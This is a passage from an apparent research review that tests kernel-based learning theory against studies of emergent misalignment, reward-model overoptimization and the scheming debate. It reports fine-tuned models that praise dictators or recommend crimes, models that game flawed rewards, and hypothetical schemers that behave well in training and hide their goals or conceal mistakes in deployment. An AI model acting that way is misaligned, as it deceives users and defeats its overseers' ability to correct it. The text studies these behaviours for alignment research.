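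This warning requires fewer assumptions than the promised gains do. In any model with a fixed kernel, the student learns the sum of the target and the teacher's errors one mode at a time, and the algebra is the same for both. How far the warning applies to a language model depends on whether fine-tuning keeps the kernel roughly fixed and on how strong the direction of the bias is in that model. A developer could estimate that strength from the kernel before training. None of the work described here has done this for a bias in human judgment, so the application to values is still an analogy, though it can be tested.

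If the claim is right, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of its students' accuracy. A well-timed student of the supervisor whose squared error of 0.30 is spread over 100 directions ends up with an error of about 0.03. If another supervisor has an error of only 0.10, but all of it lies in a leading direction, its student ends up with an error of 0.10. A developer who picked the more accurate supervisor would therefore get the less accurate student.

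## Why narrow fine-tuning changes a model's persona

Solvable models contain no personas, but a kernel measured in a language model might still capture a persona's effect. Emergent misalignment is a hard test of this idea, because fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes the model's behavior on many others.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant completes a programming task with insecure code that the user didn't ask for. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 preregistered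 questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the same code for a course on computer security, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both datasets teach a model to write nearly the same code, so the effect must depend on what the code implies about an assistant who writes it unasked.

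Later results vary a good deal with the model and the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among those with more than 200 billion parameters. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) produced it in all four much smaller models it tested, using subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of their answers were misaligned.

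Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the rates depend on the questions, judge and thresholds used. They also found, across 8 models and 13 datasets, that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

### What the kernel would have to contain

A toy model can reproduce both the effect and the control. Let f be a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful the assistant's answer is. Each situation is described by two features, which give how strongly the answer depends on the assistant's character (2 if it does, 0 if not) and on its coding habits (1 if it does, 0 if not). Whether the assistant writes insecure code unasked depends on both, so that situation is (2, 1). The answer to a user who complains of being bored depends only on character, so it is (2, 0).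 Writing insecure code for a security course depends only on coding habits, because a well-meaning assistant would write it too, so it is (0, 1).

The unasked code has a kernel value of 4 + 1 = 5 with itself and 4 with the bored user's message. Fine-tuning on the unasked code until its score reaches 1 therefore raises the score for the bored user's message to 4/5. The code for the course has a kernel value of 0 with the bored user's message, so training on it doesn't change that message's score.

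This result depends entirely on the assumed strengths. If character had strength 1 and coding habits had strength 2, the score for the bored user would rise to only 1/5, and what the model learned would stay mostly within code. Kernel regression can make a forecast from either pair of strengths, but it can't determine which pair is right for a language model. Pretraining and any earlier post-training determine the strengths, and therefore the kernel, which the theory takes as an input.

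The kernel account makes two predictions that researchers can check. First, before fine-tuning, harmful answers to broad questions should have a larger kernel value with insecure code that the user didn't request than with the same code written for a course, which means the kernel must already encode intent. Second, fine-tuning should make harmful answers more likely on the broad questions where the kernel value is larger.

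### Gradients in the starting model

Nadaf checked both claims on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. For each broad question, he paired a misaligned answer with an aligned one of the same length, and defined the margin as the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. He then took the dot product of the margin's gradient with the first step that the Adam optimizer would take on each dataset. This dot product is close to the kernel that Malladi and colleagues derived for early training. A positive value means the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

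The values were higher for the insecure code than for the course version on 69 percent of the 75 question groups. So the kernel encodes intent before any fine-tuning, but only slightly. The difference was about 7 percent of the value the two datasets shared, whereas the toy model has values of 4 and 0.

Other datasets fit the account badly. The first step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.019, compared with 0.023 for harmless chat and 0.032 for a scrambled version of the insecure code. Someone who ranked datasets by this measurement would expect harmless chat to do more damage than insecure code. All three values are thousands of times larger than that of a random direction, so the measurement detects something real text has in common, which is mostly not malice.

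The claim about questions was better supported. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each dataset for up to 375 steps and found that the first-step values, based on gradients measured beforehand, correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far each margin moved. However, the forecast also worked for the course version, and Nadaf thinks it mostly shows which margins move easily under any fine-tuning.

His models also did not reproduce the original control result. In free answers to the eight standard questions, models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the course version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. Whether a kernel can predict the original contrast therefore still needs to be tested in a model that shows it.

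In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested individual training examples instead. They used 6,000 pieces of insecure code and 6,000 matching pieces of secure code, and collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models fine-tuned on the insecure code. They scored each training example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those answers. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance level.

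| Model used to compute the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

A forecast has to use the column for the model before fine-tuning. With this many examples, chance differences between them would shift the figures by only about 0.005, so the small advantage in Qwen is probably real. The reversal in Mistral, where secure code resembled the harmful answers more than insecure code did, is probably real too. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship appears only after fine-tuning.

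The large change in Mistral suggests that fine-tuning altered the kernel, which a fixed-kernel theory assumes doesn't happen. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the gradient of the loss depends on the model's error as well as on the output gradients used to compute the kernel. Fine-tuning reduces the error on insecure code, which could change the loss gradient even if the kernel stayed fixed.

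The test might also have missed the relevant part of the kernel. To save computation, Reddy and colleagues used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers, but Vetter and colleagues found that the internal features that can cause misalignment were all in middle layers. A weak preference in single examples can add up over 6,000 examples. Still, the result counts against the idea that anyone can read the effect of insecure code directly from the starting model's gradients.

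### Distance from the training data

Activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, are easier to measure than gradients. One of the kernel's two parts in Tomihari's analysis is a dot product of activations, so two prompts with similar activations tend to have a large kernel value.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used this kind of similarity to predict where misalignment would appear. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that allow a harmful answer and measured the distance, in the starting model, between each prompt's activations and the average activations of the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, covering 12 combinations of model and dataset, and had a language model score the answers for harmfulness.

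Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate how well distance would predict harmfulness for a single prompt, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. But the pattern held across many layers, and the distance could be computed without a fine-tuned model.

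Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change its average harmfulness score by 50 points or more, and the distance also hardly predicted which additions would do this. A direction that Li, Dai and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores predicted these changes better, but fitting it requires fine-tuning the models first. Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could explain 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions from activations before fine-tuning, but only after fitting a formula to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

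A developer can use the distance between prompts to predict how far the effect of fine-tuning will spread, but not whether that effect will be harmful. A dataset of good medical advice could use the same prompts as a dataset of bad advice. In the one-step formula, the kernel determines which prompts are affected and the error determines how the responses to them change, so a forecast needs both.

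### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf reports that the persona can be found in the model's activations before fine-tuning. He ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

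He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, removing these shared persona directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, but removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. The broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on something already in the model before fine-tuning.

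Removing the directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the model may have lost the ability to play any bad character rather than a specific tendency to generalize. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third.

In a second experiment, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the same directions from the weight gradient, so that training couldn't change the weights along them. The misalignment rate was 26.6 percent, against 26.7 without the intervention. This seems at first to contradict the kernel account, because the kernel is a dot product of weight gradients, and one might expect removing those directions to block the effect.

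But a direction in the activations differs from a direction in the weights. Deleting it from the activations cuts off every path that runs through it, which removes those paths' contributions to the kernel. The intervention on the gradient stops two kinds of weight matrix from writing along the direction, but they can still write other signals that later layers may convert into it. In finished models, Nadaf identified only 0.3 percent of the total weight change with the persona. The result doesn't refute the kernel account, but it shows that locating a persona in the activations is not enough to find the weights through which training will change it.

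*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) had more success with a different way of choosing the weights. It used one kind of harmful advice to identify a sparse set of weights, then removed them before fine-tuning. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment from that kind of advice and from others.

### One persona or several

Vetter and colleagues looked for personas with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, a lot of which a person can interpret. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and evading a model's restrictions, and weakened features related to refusal and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned Gemma model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning did. In three of the models, they also tried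 features chosen at random from the same lists, which almost never had this effect.

However, the features that changed most in fine-tuning weren't the most effective ones. In another Gemma model, three features each produced a different kind of misconduct, including claims to world domination and rigid rules about how men and women should behave. This looks more like several bad personas than a single one.

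Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation. After they fine-tuned four models on insecure code, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When they instead told the same models in a system prompt to be evil, harmfulness had little consistent relationship to distance, and the average correlation was −0.08. They infer that fine-tuning doesn't switch on a general evil persona. That seems right if a persona has to be fully on or off, but in a kernel model a persona can be a set of shared parameters that different prompts depend on to different degrees. Its effects would then fade with distance, as the paper found.

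They also dispute that all emergent misalignment uses the same direction in the activations. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between three independently trained models, but all three had learned from advice. A shared direction is therefore well supported for advice datasets but doubtful for code. The kernel account is compatible with several directions, since it depends only on the total overlap between two gradients.

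The role-play results in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) are harder to explain with a fixed kernel. Costa and Vicente asked four families of models to answer a morality questionnaire as each of 100 people, rating statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its ratings before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Answers under the same persona also varied more when the question was repeated. Much of that instability also appeared after training on secure code, so only part of it has to do with harm.

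Costa and Vicente gave 1,000 descriptions of people to Qwen3-235B and measured the effective number of directions along which its activations varied. The number was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. A fixed-kernel model's features don't change during training, so such a model can change how each persona answers but can't represent personas becoming harder to tell apart. The evidence is limited to one training run per dataset, but it suggests that feature learning is involved.

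### Where the kernel's content comes from

If pretraining supplies the kernel's content, the text behind a bad persona should be in the pretraining data. The models' pretraining data is undisclosed, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

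Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so subject matter alone is evidently not enough. Li, Dai and colleagues came to a similar conclusion. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. The kernel account allows for such differences because a gradient depends on the exact form of the text as well as its meaning, but nobody has derived them from it.

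The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model had already learned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on false but otherwise harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the training answers in mathematics became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. In every subject, misalignment was greater when the model had initially assigned the training answers a lower probability.

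The one-step formula partly explains this, because an answer to which the model assigns low probability has a larger error and so causes a larger change. But the size of the change doesn't explain why the model gives harmful answers instead of only getting worse at arithmetic. Training on false answers can make harmful ones more likely only if the kernel already connects the two, perhaps because people in the pretraining text who knowingly say false things also do other bad things.

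The same researchers taught the model 12 false facts in two ways. One dataset came from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Persona vectors (activation directions for traits such as dishonesty) could be used to detect that both datasets contained something false, but not to predict before training which one would cause more misalignment.

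### Why the broad lesson may be easier

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training favors a broader solution, in which the model becomes misaligned in general. Zhang and colleagues say the evidence comes from measures of efficiency and stability. Reddy and colleagues add that the broad solution has a lower loss and more influence in the pretraining distribution.

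This resembles minimum-norm selection, in which a kernel model learns the solution with the smallest weights. The toy model has the same strengths as the earlier example with the user's tone and the correctness of the answer, so character accounts for most of the learned behavior. Relying only on character requires half the weight that relying only on coding habits does. To get the purely narrow solution, a developer would have to add ordinary questions with harmless answers to the training data.

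The comparison works better for efficiency, meaning that a solution fits the data with a small change to the weights, than for stability. If stability means that a solution still fits the data after random changes to its weights, then in a linear model, random changes of a given size worsen the fit of both solutions equally. The broad solution is more stable only if the random changes are proportional to the weights, because its weights are half as large and so change less.

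The resemblance also doesn't explain why the broad solution is easier in a language model. If the strengths were reversed, the narrow solution would have the smaller weights. The theory has to assume that the broad solution is easier, whereas Soligo and colleagues measured it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. None of their schedules produced a meaningfully better-aligned model with an equal or lower training loss. One would expect this if the data favor the broad solution, though the team tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset.

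Schreiber and Goldstein's results are harder to reconcile with the toy model, where the score for the bored user stays at 4/5 of the score for the code throughout training. They found that models master the task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 percent of the performance. The threshold for counting an answer as misaligned may explain the delay, since a steady rise in harmfulness would go unnoticed until answers began to cross it. The broad change may also depend on weaker modes, which would mean that the broad lesson is harder to learn than it seemed.

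The toy model also implies that spreading bad data over several subjects makes the broad effect worse. If four subjects each have their own habits of strength 1 and all depend on character with strength 2, fitting all four raises the score for the bored user from 4/5 to 16/17. Training on every subject changes the same character weight, so the separate habits account for less of the fit.

Nadaf tested this prediction with a fixed amount of bad data, but the results don't settle it. Spreading the data over four subjects made 26.9 percent of answers misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4 percent for single subjects, though the difference could have been chance. Training on the mixture also raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding up the weight changes from four separate models did. However, adding up the weight changes had the larger effect on the full margin, which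 also counts the aligned answers.

### A forecast or a redescription

No solvable model appears to have predicted emergent misalignment. The researchers who discovered it weren't looking for it, and the closest theoretical work, Springer and colleagues' analysis of curvature, is about how fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. The toy model fits the effect after the fact, but with different strengths it would have fit the opposite result equally well.

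The kernel account explains why insecure code changes a persona only by analogy. Its prediction about which questions the answers will change most on has been tested, and it has direct support from Nadaf's gradients in one model and indirect support from the distances that Li, Dai and colleagues measured in six. Its prediction about which data will cause harm is much less well supported. Harmless chat scored higher than insecure code in Nadaf's measurements, and in Mistral secure code did too.

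So the objection is right that a solvable model can't supply a persona, and the experiments on activations suggest that personas matter a lot. Whether a measured kernel can stand in for a persona depends on whether it can separate datasets that look alike but teach different things. The 12 false facts would be a good test, because both versions of each fact make the same false claim, and neither content filters nor persona vectors can identify the more harmful version.

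## What the theory says about reward and hidden goals

Goals are the last item on the objection's list of what solvable models lack. Developers express their goals as a reward, which never measures exactly what they want. Several solvable models describe what happens when someone selects or trains for a flawed reward. Some researchers also worry that a trained model could have a hidden goal of its own. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and both sides appeal to ideas about which solutions training tends to find.

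### Picking the best of a hundred replies

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n selection. The model writes n replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring reply. The score is a proxy for the reply's true value, meaning what the developer would think of it after a careful look. Suppose the true value V and the proxy's error X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score U = V + X then has a standard deviation of √2.

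Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 proxy scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of the winner's score, about 1.77, is true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that selection raises true value and error in proportion to their variances. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, the winner would average a score of about 5.61 but a true value of only 1.12.

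Selection also can't often produce replies that the model hardly ever writes. If a certain kind of reply has probability p, the chance that at least one of n replies is of that kind is at most np, so the chance of selecting one is also at most np, however highly the reward model scores it. For example, if the model writes a certain denial once in a million replies, best-of-100 selection will choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

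This theorem can be checked, and it holds for a language model with any goals or persona, though estimating such a small p would take several million replies. But if the developer trains the model on the winning replies and repeats the process, p can rise up to a hundredfold in each round, and after three rounds the theorem no longer rules anything out.

### When very large errors are not rare enough

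With normal errors, harder selection always raises the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which an extreme value ten times as large is about a thousand times as rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

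If the errors follow this distribution and true value is still normal, the highest-scoring of 5,000 replies has a true value of only about 0.2, compared with 2.6 for standard normal errors. With 5 million replies, the true value falls to about 0.02, while with normal errors it rises to 3.7. The highest-scoring reply nearly always has an enormous error, and replies with such errors are no better than average.

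Developers usually try to limit this kind of damage with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. It is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get a very high reward while staying very close to the original. In the example, if one percent of the model's replies scored above 1,000, its average score would rise by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If a tenth of a percent scored above 10,000, the average would rise just as much with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. The replies would be no better than before. With normal errors, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.8.

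Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Researchers can partly check whether the theorems' assumptions hold by looking at the tail of a reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues did this for two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They found that the scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and added only about 0.02 to the average score.

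The assumption that errors are independent of true value is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a reward model makes errors only on replies with a true value between −1 and 1. Very strong selection for the model's score then picks one of these replies, so the true value never exceeds 1, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

### Overoptimization in language models

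Gao and colleagues had already measured how selection and reinforcement learning go wrong in practice. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, which they call overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

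d(α − βd)

for best-of-n selection and

d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 replies. Choosing among more replies than that makes the result worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies and then tested it with up to 60,000, so it was an advance prediction. β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so they could also predict the peak for different proxy sizes. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train no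 separate reward model. It also reports that a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the formula's exact shape may not mean much.

These formulas came from experiments, not from a solvable model. The calculation with normal errors explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't explain a decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

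Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula from a solvable model. Each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation σ, any given prompt makes a fraction p of the replies relevant, and the developer has the results of M comparisons between pairs of replies. If K is the limit on the KL divergence, the average gain is at most

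σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9, even if the KL divergence is above 7.6 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to about 4.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Growth with the square root of log M fit the results much better than growth with M or the square root of M, and the fitted law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Since the law's form came from the theory and only its constants were fitted to the data, this is a tested prediction about reward in language models.

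However, the ceiling may not apply to a simple disposition. In the solvable model, comparisons give no information about replies that weren't compared. A real reward model generalizes. If it learned from a few comparisons to prefer admissions of error, it could apply that preference to any reply. The formula also doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

### A judge with the wrong target

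The solvable model in Halder and Pehlevan's *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does produce a decline. It extends linear regression so that the trained model gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single number. The model draws k outputs for each input, and a judge selects among them based on how close they are to the judge's own target. A temperature setting controls how strictly the judge selects the closest one.

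For example, suppose a model's output is how much blame it accepts for a mistake. The right amount is 1, but the model's outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's bias toward apologies puts its target at 2. If the output closest to the judge's target is always chosen, the average squared error relative to the right amount is 2 with one draw and 0.43 with five, then rises to 0.67 with twenty and approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. A few draws make up for the model's tendency to accept too little blame, but with many draws the chosen output approaches the judge's target, which is too high.

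Halder and Pehlevan show that if the judge's target is close enough to the right one, more draws always help. With a perfect judge and strict selection, the error shrinks as 1/k², where k is the number of draws. A flawed judge does more harm when selection is strict, so there is a best temperature as well as a best number of draws.

Halder and Pehlevan looked for both in language models that solved school mathematics problems while another language model judged the answers. With an imperfect judge, they found a best number of draws and a best temperature. With a nearly ideal judge, the error fell as a power law, though with a different exponent from the simple model's. Earlier researchers had seen that extra draws can hurt, but Halder and Pehlevan knew of no earlier report of a best temperature. The best temperature was therefore a successful prediction, though a qualitative one. Their derivation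 also shows that a judge's mistaken target can be enough to cause overoptimization.

### Solvable models of reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection leaves the model's parameters alone, while reinforcement learning changes them, which is much harder to solve. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, solve one part of it. In temporal-difference learning, an agent estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. It corrects each estimate using the reward it receives and its own estimate for the next situation. Since the agent learns partly from its own noisy estimates, the average error levels off at a height proportional to

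ηγ²/B,

where η is the learning rate, γ is the weight on future rewards and B is the number of episodes in each training step. Doubling B therefore halves the remaining error. The predicted dependence on η and B also held in a standard control task in which a car has to get up a hill.

This theory makes no prediction about overoptimization because it assumes the reward is correct. The agent has fixed features and never changes how it acts. Bordelon and colleagues call the work a first step and say that combining it with a theory of how agents learn to act remains difficult.

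*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that learns to make a series of yes-or-no choices, each by checking the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. A "teacher" with ideal weights determines which choices are right, but the agent is told only whether the whole series earned a reward. If all 13 choices in a series must be right, an untrained agent guessing at random earns a reward on average once in 8,192 attempts. If seven of the 13 are enough, it earns a reward half the time, but a rewarded series can contain up to six mistakes, which training reinforces along with the right choices.

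The equations predict that an agent with the lenient rule learns faster at first but ends up less accurate. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in two video games. In one, agents trained with four lives improved quickly, but agents trained with a single life eventually did better. They also show that penalties for failure can speed up early learning but can leave the agent stuck with poor weights if they are too large.

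This comes closer to the effects of a flawed reward, since a lenient reviewer is a common flaw. But the agent's accuracy levels off too low instead of rising and then falling, so the model doesn't reproduce overoptimization. The agent's choices also don't affect which situations it meets next. For language models, the result shows only that the effect is possible, and the experiments in games support only its direction.

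None of these models represents a goal inside the learner. The reward model, the judge and the teacher are all outside it. The temporal-difference agent comes closest, because it estimates future reward, but the estimate never affects its actions. The perceptron acts but doesn't estimate the results of its actions. In the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, the part that estimated reward and the part that chose actions had learned different rules. Neither theory can describe such a mismatch because each covers only one of these parts.

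### The counting argument for scheming

Scheming means that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. More varied training data wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Examples in which a user doubts a correct answer can distinguish a model that responds to its own mistakes from one that responds to the user's tone. But a schemer would give the approved reply in every conversation it recognized as training.

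Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* gives several reasons to think training could produce such a model, including a counting argument. A model without a hidden agenda needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve that goal. If more of the models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers, then, other things equal, we should expect training to find a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which he calls "hazy". In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

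In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from all those that fit the training problems would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. Yet trained networks do generalize.

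This happens even though networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data, and these networks often had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds. They conclude that training is nothing like a random choice among the functions that fit. In their view, the argument fails because it treats all possible outcomes as equally likely.

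This is a good reply to the strict version, and even some people who worry about scheming agree that a uniform distribution over goals is a bad model of training. The general form of such arguments, described in the essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, assumes that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. For addition, experiments supply that reason, because a network that memorizes its training problems fails an ordinary test on new ones. They don't supply it for goals, because a schemer would also do well on new problems of the same kind as those in training.

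Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that performance in training predicts performance on test data that look fairly different from the training data. This strengthens their case, but those tests measured accuracy on tasks, not how a model behaves when its input suggests that nobody is checking.

### What networks find easy to learn

Belrose and Pope give reasons to think that training disfavors schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in training. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. This argument seems weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, since it can use many passes through the network.

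The point about smooth functions is close to what solvable models describe. A kernel model learns strong modes before weak ones, and for many common kernels the strong modes are the smooth ones. But which differences count as small depends on the kernel. Suppose every training conversation contains a mistake by the model and signs of a test, and the target is 1 for admitting the mistake. A feature of strength 2 is the same in tests and in real use, while another of strength 1 is positive in tests and negative in real use. These are the strengths used earlier for tone and correctness, so the output in real use is again 3/5, and the model still admits its mistakes.

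If the strengths are reversed, the output is −3/5, and the model conceals its mistakes in real use although no training example rewarded concealment. It isn't scheming, because it doesn't behave well in training for the sake of a goal, but its users would be no better off than if it were scheming. How subtle the signs of a test are to a language model therefore depends on how strongly it represents them. Feng and colleagues' models learned to use a phrase only when a marker in the prompt called for it, so networks can learn to respond sharply to a small cue when training rewards it.

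Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a hidden goal to find. They think talk of goals is just a way to describe patterns of behavior. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how evolution could produce frogs that aim at flies rather than at little black dots, since either kind of frog would catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that a frog has no inner goal precise enough to decide between the two. Even if that is right, someone can still test how a frog responds to a black dot that isn't a fly. Likewise, a developer who doubts that models have goals still has to ask what they will do outside training.

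Another of Belrose and Pope's examples combines an inner objective with selection. A hospital's planning system generates N plans with a language model, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the safest. They expect that a very large N would lead to overoptimization, with plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than schemes to blackmail the hospital. The bound from best-of-n selection partly supports them. If one in a billion of the language model's plans involves blackmail, the chance that the best of 1,000 does is at most one in a million. However, the bound assumes that the language model itself isn't a schemer, which is the point in dispute.

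### Simplicity as a volume of parameters

Carlsmith also discusses a simplicity argument. A schemer can have almost any goal, so training could give it a very simple one, while an honest model needs a more specific and therefore more complex goal. If training tends to find simple solutions, it might produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope object that simplicity is ambiguous. If it means having a short description, which goal is simpler depends on the language of the description. Choosing a language in which likely solutions have short descriptions only restates which solutions are likely.

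Singular learning theory has a definition of complexity that doesn't depend on choosing a language. It is based on how much of the parameter space fits the data almost as well as a given solution does. If ε is the extra loss allowed, the volume of these parameters shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and λ measures the solution's complexity. When one weight must be close to an exact value and the loss grows as the square of the deviation, λ is 1/2. Two such weights give 1, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. In a sense, this is a counting argument over parameter settings instead of goals.

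*You Are What You Eat*, by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (2025), uses this measure of complexity to warn that a simple misaligned solution can beat a more complex aligned one, even if the misaligned one has a slightly higher loss. Suppose that an honest solution and a scheming one have equal loss, but the honest one needs 20 more weights to be exactly right, so its λ is larger by 10. After a million examples, the theory's leading terms favor the scheming solution by a factor of about 10^60. If the scheming solution needs the 20 extra weights instead, they favor the honest one by the same factor.

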